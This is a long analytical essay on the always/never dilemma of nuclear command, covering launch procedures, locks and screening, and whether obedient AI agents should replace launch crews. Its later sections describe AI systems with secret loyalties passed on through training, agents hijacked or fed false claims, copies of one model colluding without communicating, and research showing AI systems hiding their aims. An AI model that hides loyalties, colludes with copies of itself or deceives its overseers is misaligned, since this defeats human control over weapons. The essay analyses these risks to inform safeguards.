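# The always/never dilemma of nuclear command and obedient AI agents

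## The always/never requirement and how a launch order is carried out

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules and equipment through which a government decides whether to use nuclear weapons and gets its forces to carry out the decision. It must ensure that the weapons always work when the leadership properly orders their use, even during an attack, and that nobody ever uses them otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these two requirements the always/never dilemma.

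For now, people carry out launch orders, and an officer could fail by firing without authority or by not firing on a genuine order. An officer could also refuse because the order looks reckless, and most of the world might be glad of that failure. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on instruction, make it reasonable to ask what would happen if perfectly obedient machines replaced these people. Some of the old dangers would clearly shrink, but it is harder to say whether the total danger would, and that depends on what each person in the chain is there to do.

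### Two demands in conflict

Feaver set out the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, and summarized it in an article from the same period. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019), a dissertation on command systems in India, Pakistan and South Africa, quotes Feaver as saying that leaders want high assurance that the weapons "will always work when directed" (the Always requirement) and similar assurance that they will "never be used in the absence of authorized direction" (the Never requirement).

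Scott Sagan took up Feaver's phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book on nuclear accidents and near-accidents. He wrote more bluntly, in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that political authorities had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". The forces had to be ready to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after absorbing a catastrophic first strike. They also had to avoid any serious accident, accidental detonation or unauthorized use. Sagan thought the commands had done worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should have expected.

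A simple case shows why the demands conflict. Suppose a missile cannot be armed without a code that only the capital holds. A rogue colonel at the missile base cannot arm it, but an enemy who destroys the capital or cuts its communications also prevents the missile from being armed. If the colonel has the code in advance, the missile can still be armed after such an attack, but the country then depends on the colonel staying steady under attack. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, made the same point to the US Senate about predelegation, which gives lower commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons.

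The Always requirement, like Never, helps protect humanity. Feaver argues that if adversaries believe a first strike could leave an arsenal unusable, they have a powerful incentive to strike first, and early, in any crisis. An unreliable arsenal can therefore cause a war. Some safety measures do not reduce reliability, and Feaver credits earlier leaders with improvements that did not worsen the dilemma. A warhead sensor that blocks detonation until the weapon has gone through the spin and change in altitude of a real flight seems to be one such improvement, since it guards against the detonation of a dropped bomb without interfering with a genuine order.

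Positive control covers the measures that ensure the forces carry out a valid order, such as backup command aircraft and constant drill. Negative control covers the measures that prevent the use of weapons without a valid order, such as coded locks and the two-person rule, under which no one may act alone on a weapon or a launch order. Usage varies somewhat. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the land-based missile force, uses "positive control" but calls negative control "nuclear surety". Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, notes that scholars have given the two terms several meanings.

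A country's balance between "always" and "never" is either assertive or delegative. Under assertive command, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons to themselves, while under delegative command, lower commanders have it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications, the systems for warning, decision and transmission of orders), explains the difference by what happens when communication from the leadership stops. An assertive force fails safe, meaning that nothing launches, while a delegative force fails deadly, because whoever has the weapons can still fire them. Ability is separate from authority, since a crew may have everything it needs to launch but no permission to do so.

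Narang now considers this two-way split too static. No head of state can personally fire a missile, so every nuclear state gives others the ability at some point, but states differ in when they do it. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, therefore adds a middle type, conditional control, in which leaders keep tight control of the weapons in peacetime and give it up early in a crisis. Narang hypothesizes that Pakistan works this way, because it fears that Indian attacks would soon cut its communications.

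### Who may give the order

In the United States, the president may order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, an arrangement called sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, finds that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to concentrate this authority in a single head of state.

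In the United States, presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a way to restrain their use. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's history and analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote back by hand that it was not to be used against Japan without the president's express authority. President Harry Truman, who had done little more than let the first two bombings proceed under existing plans, now took control. Three years later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use the bomb. This was a practical worry, because the bombs of the time had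 no locks and anyone who possessed one could set it off. In September 1948 the National Security Council made presidential control written policy in a paper called NSC-30.

The rule has stayed the same since then, but its justification has changed almost completely. Truman wanted to restrain eager commanders. Once the Soviet Union could attack with little warning, speed became the main argument for leaving the decision to one person, and a rule made for negative control came to serve positive control as well. Nearly every step of the launch procedure reflects that second purpose.

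### From warning to launch

Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. American planners designed the launch procedure mainly for the first kind.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it leaves the ground. Ground stations pass the data to the joint US–Canadian air defense command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center, a war room in the Pentagon. Radars at five sites can pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Radar and infrared work on different physical principles, so a false alarm is less likely when they agree. Teams of analysts at the Colorado and Nebraska commands assess the raw warning data, which almost nobody further down the chain ever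 sees. But Greg Weaver, a former senior nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty" in early warning.

If the warning looks serious, the teams bring in progressively more senior people and finally the president. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command would normally join this emergency conference. When the discussion turns to nuclear options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon war room converts it into a formal decision conference. At least half a dozen informed people are supposed to take part, but the number may be much lower in practice. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving foreign missile launches, notification often failed to reach the advisers in time. Sometimes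 none of them checked in, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

Time is short because missiles from the other side of the world arrive in about 30 minutes and missiles from nearby submarines in about 15. Blair, a former missile launch officer, puts the briefing at as little as 30 seconds in some situations and the time for decision at six minutes or less; the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of under ten minutes. Defenders of the current posture dispute how binding that deadline is. They argue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning and that enough US forces would survive a first attack to answer it later. They are right about the policy and the hardware, but Blair objects that the military rehearses a script in which everyone expects the president to authorize retaliation at once, and that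 a president who has rarely practiced may find it hard to depart from the script.

The president alone decides whether to order a launch. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase holding a book of prepared strike options that lawyers have already reviewed. (Knight-Boyle describes communications equipment in the briefcase as well, but Blair says there is none.) The president can also ask for a new plan, though in a crisis planners would have time to build only a small one. The president may consult all of the advisers or none. The defense secretary does not confirm the order, contrary to what many people believe.

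The war room then challenges the president to prove his identity with a code printed on a card known as the "biscuit". The code only establishes who is speaking and does not unlock any weapon. War room staff turn the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the time to launch, codes that show the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it takes a minute or two. War on the Rocks describes how a president could authenticate once to approve both a strike and a contingency plan, after which the military could order the follow-on strike without further authentication.

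It is not entirely clear when in this sequence a senior officer could still stop a bad order. Retired General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers at the command center would ask questions and would have to refuse an illegal order. Blair's account implies that this works only during the conference. The war room normally sends the message directly to the crews, and senior commanders who receive it at the same moment would almost certainly be too late to cancel it. The accounts are compatible, and together they imply that the last informed human judgment comes before the message goes out.

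Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the officers who run the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, work in pairs on 24-hour shifts, 60 feet underground, and confirm each checklist step aloud. When a message arrives, they open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare codes. Blair notes that the codes in the message belong to the war room and its alternates, and that the president never holds them. If the codes match, the crew therefore knows that a command center sent the message, but assumes that a president authorized it. Knight-Boyle concludes that launch officers would have effectively no context for why the order was given. They would not know whether an attack was under way, so they could not judge whether the order was lawful.

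To launch, the two officers turn keys and switches at the same moment. On the Cold War equipment that the National Park Service describes, the switches stood 12 feet apart so that one person could not work both. Turning them sends a "launch vote" to the missiles, but one crew's vote is not enough to launch them. A squadron has 50 missiles and five crews, and votes from two different crews are enough, according to Knight-Boyle, Wiese and a photo caption in the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. Four of the ten officers can therefore carry out the launch even if the other six refuse. Wiese adds that an airborne command post can launch the missiles by radio even if every crew underground is out of action.

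Suppose each crew refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the five vote to launch is then 1 − *r*⁵ − 5*r*⁴(1 − *r*). If each crew is as likely to refuse as to comply, the squadron still launches about 81 percent of the time. If each crew instead has a one in a thousand chance of trying to launch without orders, the chance that two or more try at once is only about one in 100,000, and they would still lack the unlock codes. Crews with the same training who read the same message probably don't decide fully independently. Even so, the design protects against both a rogue crew and a reluctant one, and it treats reluctance as a fault for the other crews to work around.

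Fewer people take part in a submarine launch, and each one matters more. Four officers reportedly have to take part: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The procedure leaves some room for doubt, because according to Blair a submarine that received a launch order with no earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it. Submarine missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order, while land-based missiles can leave within a couple of minutes. Nobody can recall either kind after launch. Bombers need around eight hours to come within reach of their targets.

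When the president contacts the military first, the steps are the same but there is no deadline. The staff in the war room have time to ask why and to call in advisers, but they still cannot veto the order.

Other states have arranged the chain differently. In Russia, according to Arceneaux, the procedure for authorizing use involves the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff together. Britain is unusual because, as Narang notes, its missile submarines carry everything the crew needs to launch, even if communications with London are lost. Under Narang's scheme, Britain therefore delegates the ability to launch in peacetime and relies on its procedures and people to prevent misuse.

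### Two meanings of "never"

American safeguards against unauthorized use are strong, and Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low. But a president could believe a false warning and order retaliation. The president is entitled to give that order, so the biscuit would match, the message would be genuine and the crews would turn their keys. The country would have started a nuclear war by mistake with every part of the system working. Under Feaver's definition, the Never requirement would still have been met, because the president authorized the launch.

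The "never" in the classic requirement means that nuclear weapons are never used without authority. It doesn't cover a launch that is authorized but unwise. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* describes the same gap in US institutions, which have checks to verify that the forces carry out a president's orders correctly but few rules to certify that a nuclear attack is justified. According to Knight-Boyle, protection against an unwise launch depends on people who understand the law and are willing to stand up to a president.

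Wellerstein thinks the main worry is an order that many people would agree was poor but would feel compelled to carry out anyway, rather than the usual example in discussions of this gap, a "crazy president" who orders a strike on a quiet afternoon. Mental illness is seldom that obvious, and a terrible decision in a crisis, perhaps urged on by belligerent advisers, is both more likely and harder for subordinates to recognize. Weaver, speaking from inside the system, similarly says there is not much protection against a president who becomes erratic during a war.

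War on the Rocks restates the Never requirement as no launch unless someone has given a *legal* order, which would bring part of the second meaning into the first. It is clearer to call an order valid if it really comes from someone entitled to give it, and to treat lawfulness separately. Unauthorized use then means use without a valid order, and reckless authorized use means use on a valid order that is unlawful, mistaken or grossly unwise.

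### The obedient AI agent

An obedient AI agent is an AI system that carries out every valid order as the person who gave it intends, and does nothing it wasn't ordered to do. This idealization is useful for separating the problems caused by disobedience and error in the execution chain (the people and machines between the leader's order and the launch) from the problems that would remain if that chain worked flawlessly.

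The definition assumes that the agent recognizes a valid order, although a real machine at a missile base would have to rely on the same codes as today's crews and could observe the president no better than they can. It also assumes that the agent does not panic, defect or secretly decide not to fight. The agent also does what the giver of the order meant, so it would not carry out a garbled message literally if the result would be absurd. A leader who orders retaliation presumably means to answer a real attack, so an agent with evidence of a false alarm might best serve the leader's intention by reporting it before acting. But if the leader hears the evidence and repeats the order, the agent obeys.

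The idealization is fairly close to existing practice. Wiese describes the Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program, which checks everyone with access to nuclear weapons. It screens out people who seem more likely than others to attempt a launch without orders, as well as people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. A perfectly obedient machine would meet both criteria better than any human candidate.

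In testimony to the Senate, Feaver set a stricter test, asking whether subordinates in the command system would do what they were supposed to, "no more and no less", but "with appropriate judgment". An obedient AI agent meets the first part by definition, but the definition doesn't include judgment. Feaver considered judgment important enough to add that taking people out of the launch sequence had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood doing so to be "foolhardy in the extreme".

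## Preventing unauthorized launches, with locks and with obedient machines

An agent that acts only on orders will never fire a nuclear weapon on its own initiative, so obedience seems to directly meet the Never requirement. How much safety it would add depends on how much danger the present safeguards leave. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear doctrine lists coded locks, personnel monitoring and the two-person concept as measures against accidental or unauthorized use. The United States also keeps the codes away from the crews. Several of these safeguards were introduced later than one might expect, and most work better in peacetime than in war.

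### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists the people it should stop: enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. The original worry was allies. Around 1960, American inspectors visited bases in Germany and Turkey where allied planes stood ready with American nuclear weapons aboard. On one runway they found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of a plane with a fully operational weapon, guarded by a single 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without authority, but Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

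In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the American missiles in Turkey still had no locks. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than allow a launch without the president's permission.

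The first locks were three-digit mechanical combinations. A four-digit version let two people each know half the code. Later electronic models take 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. A thief might ignore the code and rewire the weapon, so from 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory worked on weapons that become useless when someone tampers with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that the approach worked.

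Nuclear weapons also contain safety devices that guard against accidents and are easy to confuse with locks. One is the strong link, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes in detail. It is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the firing system until a particular signal arrives, and lightning or a fire is very unlikely to produce that signal. But the signal usually isn't secret, so a strong link would do little to stop an insider who knew how the weapon worked.

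The armed services long resisted coded locks. They eventually accepted them partly because the locks let them keep control of weapons that were scattered in a tense period to make them harder to destroy. But the locks spread slowly. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963), officials put off any decision on locks for the main land-based missile until they had a feasibility report. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the secretary of defense learned that many of the shorter-range weapons had no locks. Fitting the rest took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the old mechanical locks.

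In the United States, the Air Force had coded controls on its bombers and long-range missiles by about 1977. Blair, the former launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking code in the Minuteman silos to eight zeros, which would have made the lock almost useless for stopping an unauthorized launch by the crews. The Air Force has denied this.

The Navy waited longest to adopt locks. It argued that nobody was likely to capture a submarine at sea, that no foreigners had custody of the weapons, and that messages might not get through. Knight-Boyle notes that crews that lost contact with their commanders were still technically able to launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing coded control devices for all submarine missiles. For most of the nuclear age, an elaborate procedure that needed the cooperation of much of the crew kept a submarine crew from starting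 a war.

A lock stops only people who lack the code, and in a war leaders have to release the codes. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards focus on the period before a president first authorizes nuclear use. The danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike, when leaders are trying to keep the war small. Arceneaux expects Russian forces to remove their locks as they mobilize, which would give Russia the same weakness earlier.

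### Codes, partners and screening

The Department of Defense requires missile, submarine and bomber crews to receive a code from outside before they can use their weapons. This extends the lock from the weapon to the whole launch system. It stops a crew from acting alone, even if every member agrees, but it does not stop the war-room staff, who hold the codes.

The two-person rule is older, and the armed services had widely adopted it by the early 1960s. It requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each person must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized act, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads cannot serve as the second person for a technician who is opening one. The rule stops a saboteur who acts alone, but it does not stop two people who conspire, and it may not stop one who holds a gun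 on the other.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) says that people with access to secret information on how someone might bypass a weapon's protections may not join a two-person team that could reach a weapon. The directive defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen.

Screening is meant to keep dangerous people out of both roles. The Personnel Reliability Program, which also dates from the early 1960s, begins with a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview. Supervisors then watch for signs of trouble and remove people who show them. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) reports that the program covered 119,625 people in 1975 and removed 5,128 of them. In 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900,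 or 2.9 percent. Over the whole period, drug abuse was the most common cause of removal, at 30 percent, while alcohol accounted for 11 percent.

The 1,900 people removed over a year included some who had merely shown a poor attitude, so Abrams reads the figures loosely in concluding that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time. The people whom nobody removed are a better reason to worry. Between July 1989 and January 1990, three certified men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed seven people. One had commanded a submarine group there. The other two were fire-control technicians on missile submarines, in posts that the Navy classed as "critical" because the people in them could, with others, cause a launch. One technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to have trained as an assassin, and people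 around him knew this but didn't tell his superiors.

None of the three tried to use a nuclear weapon, and none could have done so alone. But their submarines belonged to the force that still had no external lock, so preventing an unauthorized launch depended mostly on screening and on the number of people needed for a launch. Screening may also lapse when it matters most. The Pentagon had described it as a peacetime program whose procedures might be impractical in war, and Abrams points out that in a crisis people who had never passed the screening might end up in control of weapons.

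### How much still depends on people

Knight-Boyle's judgment that an unauthorized American launch is very unlikely seems right for peacetime today. A missile crew would lack the codes to launch. An officer with access to the codes would have to get past colleagues in the war room, and a technician trying to tamper with a warhead would have a trained partner watching.

The risk of an unauthorized launch is harder to quantify than the risk of an accident. For accidents, the Department of Defense can set numerical limits. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. Engineers can test whether a switch meets such a limit by heating it, dropping it and sending it the wrong signals. No comparable test can show whether the system would stop a person who wants to defeat it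 and has years to work out how.

Preventing unauthorized launches depends more on people in a crisis, once the codes have gone out, and in countries that give commanders working weapons from the start. Arceneaux distinguishes between a commander who deliberately defies the chain of command and one who fires without authority because enemy troops are about to overrun the position and there is no time to ask. The second commander may be loyal and sane, and psychiatric screening would not identify him.

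### What obedient agents would remove

If obedient AI agents replaced the officers, they would not start a war on their own or panic, because they would act only on valid orders. An agent facing enemy troops would let them overrun the position if its orders did not cover the case, which may or may not be what leaders in the capital would have wanted. Agents also wouldn't mutiny, drink, conceal a breakdown or sell a warhead in their custody, and they have no families for anyone to threaten.

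Obeying valid orders also means ignoring invalid ones, even from a superior. A general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command around 1960, later recalled worrying that Power was unstable and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. Human crews have long training in obeying senior generals. Obedient agents would have required the president's order to launch, regardless of Power's rank.

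Obedient agents would reduce the danger of unauthorized launch most where the locks are weakest. They would make much more difference on the submarines of 1989, or in a force that hands out usable weapons early in a crisis, than in today's American missile silos, where external codes already limit the danger.

Some insiders would remain, since people would still guard, transport and repair the weapons unless robots replaced them too. The people who build, train, test and update the agents would become a new group of insiders. A conspirator who wants to turn human crews has to approach officers one at a time, and any of them might report it, whereas someone who can alter the agents' software doesn't need to approach anyone at the missile base. The new group would need screening at least as strict as crews undergo now, and many of its members would probably work for private companies.

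### An order that only looks valid

A real agent could recognize a valid order only by its codes, and codes can be lost. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff removed his clothes and threw them away, along with the card he needed to prove his identity to the war room. Knight-Boyle recounts that the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital trash can. President Clinton reportedly lost his for months.

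A hospital cleaner who found the card could not have started a war with it alone. The cleaner would also have had to reach the war room and convince officers who know the president's voice and would want to know why he was calling. If an agent ran the war room, it would have to make those checks. A design that treated the code as sufficient proof would remove a safeguard that appears in no technical specification.

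Further down the chain, a human crew would do little better than an obedient agent against a good forgery, since it sees almost nothing except the message. Submarine crews would reportedly seek confirmation of an unexpected order, but a designer could give an agent the same instruction. Protection against forged messages at this level therefore depends on the codes, and the recipient's obedience makes little difference.

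An attacker could also change the agent instead of the message. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that developers in a hurry would reuse the same software in many military systems, so that a few vulnerabilities could compromise most of them. They add that AI systems will by default have much less context than people, which makes them easier to fool. Someone could feed them false reports of recent events, or train them further on false claims.

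The old equipment in nuclear command systems had no connection to the internet, which gave it crude protection against this sort of attack. Knight-Boyle expects the modernized equipment to be more exposed. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams writes that the reviews governments use to look for weaknesses have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, neither of which is safe to assume for advanced AI.

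For a launch system, the chance of unauthorized use includes the chance that someone has tampered with the agent. A hijacked agent is no longer obedient, so hijacking is no objection to a perfectly obedient agent, but any agent a government can buy could be hijacked.

An all-machine chain would also break a small rule in American weapon design. One of the two strong links in a modern warhead opens only to a signal that indicates human intent. The Department of Defense does not allow the weapon to store this signal and requires a human to enter it. If an agent entered it, the signal would show only that a machine had accepted a message.

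### Loyal to whom?

Davidson and colleagues describe two ways an AI system could end up serving the wrong people. A system with a singular loyalty openly obeys a particular leader or small group over the law and the institution. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution while working for someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it or a foreign government.

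In their account, singular loyalty can begin without anyone intending harm. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can reasonably ask that military systems follow his orders. In one of their scenarios, during a tense rivalry with another power, developers train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority if they conflict. The system then sometimes follows an illegal order.

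In nuclear command, the difference between loyalty to a person and loyalty to an office is clearest when a president's term ends. Suppose a defeated president refuses to leave and orders a nuclear strike one minute after the successor takes the oath. The former president no longer has the authority to give that order, so a launch would be unauthorized use. An agent loyal to the person would carry out the order promptly and competently, while one loyal to the office would reject it.

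The two agents behave identically as long as the person holds the office, so testers could not tell them apart with ordinary drills. They would have to stage a transfer of power convincingly enough that the agent did not recognize it as a test.

A secret loyalty is harder to find because the system would try to hide it. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely source is the leadership of an AI company that has handed much of its research to AI systems. An executive could have those systems build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after, until the armed forces acquired a system that had it. The military's checks at the time of purchase might then come too late. The evidence for this is mixed. Researchers have shown that such deception is possible by building AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. But in April 2025 Davidson and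 colleagues judged this deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Their argument is about what happens as AI takes over more of its own development.

Machines are in some ways easier to check than people. Nobody can run a launch officer through ten thousand simulated crises or read a record of everything that shaped him. Auditors can do something like both with an AI system, and can also study its internal activity. But disloyalty is harder to spot in a machine. The technician at Bangor showed warning signs that others could have reported, while a capable agent with a hidden loyalty would have an excellent service record. The overall balance depends on whether the auditors are as capable as the developers. Davidson and colleagues fear that they won't be, especially if one AI project is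 well ahead of the rest.

### Orders that can mean two things

A loyal agent that no one has tampered with can receive a real order and still do something its commander did not intend. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) illustrates this with the British cavalry at Balaclava in 1854. Lord Raglan, watching from a ridge, ordered the cavalry to advance and stop the enemy from carrying away the guns. It was clear from the ridge which guns he meant, but the officers in the valley could see only one set, a fortified Russian battery at the end of a mile of open ground. The Light Brigade charged it, and within twenty minutes 278 of its 670 men were dead or wounded.

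Getto uses the story mainly as a warning about AI systems that recommend actions to human commanders, which puts the machine on Raglan's ridge. The story applies at least as well to an obedient agent in the valley, receiving the order. An agent that tries to carry out the intent of an order may still lack information that was visible to whoever gave it.

An obedient agent is free to ask what an order means, but asking helps only if the agent can reach someone who knows the answer. At Balaclava, Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, asked which guns the order meant, and the messenger seems to have pointed in the wrong direction. In a nuclear war, the agent may have no way to contact the person who could answer.

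A standard American launch order carries little danger of misinterpretation because the message specifies a prepared plan and a time. Conditional orders require more interpretation. If a president approves one strike now and another in case the enemy escalates, someone has to decide whether a particular explosion at sea counts as escalation. An agent that wrongly decides it does will use a nuclear weapon that its commander did not mean to release, even though it may be trying to obey.

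Conversation is even easier to misread. A president who tells the conference "let's be ready to go with the second option" may be giving an order or thinking aloud. At present, an officer turns that talk into a coded message, and would presumably check what the president meant first. An AI agent in the officer's place should also check, and should treat silence or a broken line as no order. That default protects against unauthorized use but makes retaliation less certain.

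### When two people claim to be in charge

Codes and loyalty to the office both depend on people agreeing who holds the office, and sometimes they don't agree. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve. The president can then declare himself fit, and the vice president and cabinet have four days to contest it. Most scholars think the vice president stays in charge during those days, but the wording is unclear enough that a president could claim otherwise. Each side could issue launch orders, or orders not to launch, and sincerely believe them valid.

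Armed forces have come close to this. During the revolt of French generals against President de Gaulle in 1961, the government reportedly set off a nuclear device in Algeria as a test to keep it out of the rebels' hands. In Washington in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behavior, told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a launch order. As Knight-Boyle notes, subordinates would have had no obligation to follow Schlesinger's instruction. An agent loyal to the office of president would have ignored it, since only Nixon was entitled to decide.

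Obedience cannot settle a dispute over who holds launch authority, because the agent must already know whom to obey. Someone has to write a rule in advance, and the obvious rules are all unattractive. If the agent obeys whoever has working codes, a faction needs only to seize the code room to control the arsenal. If the agent waits for a court or legislature to rule, an enemy could disable the deterrent by killing a president whose succession is open to challenge. The agent could also weigh the constitutional arguments itself, but that would require considerable judgment from a machine meant only to obey.

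Davidson and colleagues see a further problem with that last approach. Armed forces may not trust an AI system to interpret the spirit of the law, and may train it to follow the letter instead. A leader could then use a capable AI adviser to find a loophole that the system would accept but human officers would dismiss. Bad legal arguments can persuade people too, but a leader would have to persuade many officers and could not rehearse on an exact copy of each one beforehand.

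### Why two copies are not two people

Under the two-person rule, the second person is there to notice when the first does something wrong. This works only if the same fault is unlikely to affect both at once. Requiring two agents to agree before anything happens is a natural way to apply the rule to machines, but it doesn't provide this check if the agents are copies of one system.

Analysts estimate that a single strong link will fail to keep stray energy out of a warhead in about one in a thousand cases. To get below one in a million, weapon designers use two different strong links, one that responds to the signal of human intent and one that responds to the motion of a real flight. The two failure probabilities can be multiplied because a flaw in one link is no reason to expect a flaw in the other.

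The same arithmetic applies to a pair of guardians. Suppose each has a probability *p* of attempting an unauthorized act in some period, and the correlation between them is *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always act alike. The chance that both attempt it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is one in a thousand, two independent guardians will both attempt it once in a million periods on average. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to about once in 10,000. Two copies that receive the same inputs and share the same defect have a correlation close to 1, so the second copy adds almost no protection.

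The earlier figure of about one in 100,000, for two of a missile squadron's five crews trying to launch at once, assumed that the crews act independently. Five copies of one agent would all go wrong together, so the agent would have to be a hundred times more trustworthy than a single crew to match that figure. It might be, but somebody would have to establish that before deployment, and a failure that rare would hardly ever show up in testing.

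A second copy is useful if one computer breaks down or an attacker reaches only one of them, because the other can still refuse to go along. It doesn't protect against a flaw in the design, a hidden loyalty from training, or a forged order good enough to fool the first copy.

Copies of the same model could also collude more easily than people can. A human plotter has to take the risk of asking someone to join, while two copies with the same hidden loyalty can each predict what the other will do without asking. The rule that keeps experts on bypassing locks away from the weapons is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, unless its developers can be sure it never learned how to bypass them.

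Using agents from rival companies would help, because they would be much more like two people than two copies of one agent would be. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers, but warn that variety can be superficial. Agents with different training and instructions might all descend from one compromised model, or the same secretly loyal AI researchers might have designed otherwise unrelated systems. Buyers would need to trace each agent's origins, much as investigators now check an officer's background.

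### How far the claim holds

Obedience prevents any unauthorized use that would have started with someone in the execution chain. For an ideal agent, this is true almost by definition. The gain is modest in peacetime America, because locks and external codes already leave a rogue crew with little it can do. It would be greater in a war or in a country with weaker locks. But under those conditions codes also pass through more hands, messages get garbled and people may disagree about who is in charge, so the dangers that obedience doesn't address would be greater too.

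Real agents would add the risk that one defect or one hidden loyalty runs through the whole force. It is hard to say whether that risk would be larger or smaller than the human one it replaced. A government that deployed agents anyway would have good reason to keep every lock it now has, because a compromised agent in a silo would be about as helpless without the codes as a rogue officer. An agent whose loyalty nobody can verify would pose the greatest risk of unauthorized use in the war room, where the locks offer no such protection because whoever composes the launch message already has the codes.

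## Guaranteeing retaliation, with delegated authority and with automation

An obedient agent does nothing until it receives an order, and an enemy could try to stop the order from arriving. A surprise attack might kill the president before anyone could ask for a decision, cut the links between the capital and the forces, or destroy the missiles in their silos. Obedience solves none of these problems. It removes the risk that crews refuse a genuine order, but the American system already handles refusal fairly well, since four willing officers out of ten can launch a squadron's missiles. The harder problem for the Always requirement is deciding what the forces should do when nobody is left to command them.

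### Replacing a dead president

*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) compares several ways to keep command going after a president dies. By law the presidency passes to the vice president, then to the leaders of the two houses of Congress, then to the cabinet. This could take too long in a nuclear war. One attack on Washington might kill most of the people on the list, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Military command could instead pass from the president to the defense secretary, then down through the senior officers. That would be faster, but the courts might not accept it, and if communications were intermittent, several people could each believe they were in command.

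Predelegation avoids much of this. A commander who keeps to the conditions the president set in advance acts legally, and the president can take charge again once communications return. Predelegation also costs almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive every possible attack would be extremely expensive and might be impossible to build.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower relied on predelegation far more than the public knew. In late 1956 he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957, according to a chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1959 he approved instructions to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe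 and the Atlantic. Kennedy left those instructions in place. Johnson approved nearly identical ones in March 1964 and, during that year's election campaign, denied that such authority existed.

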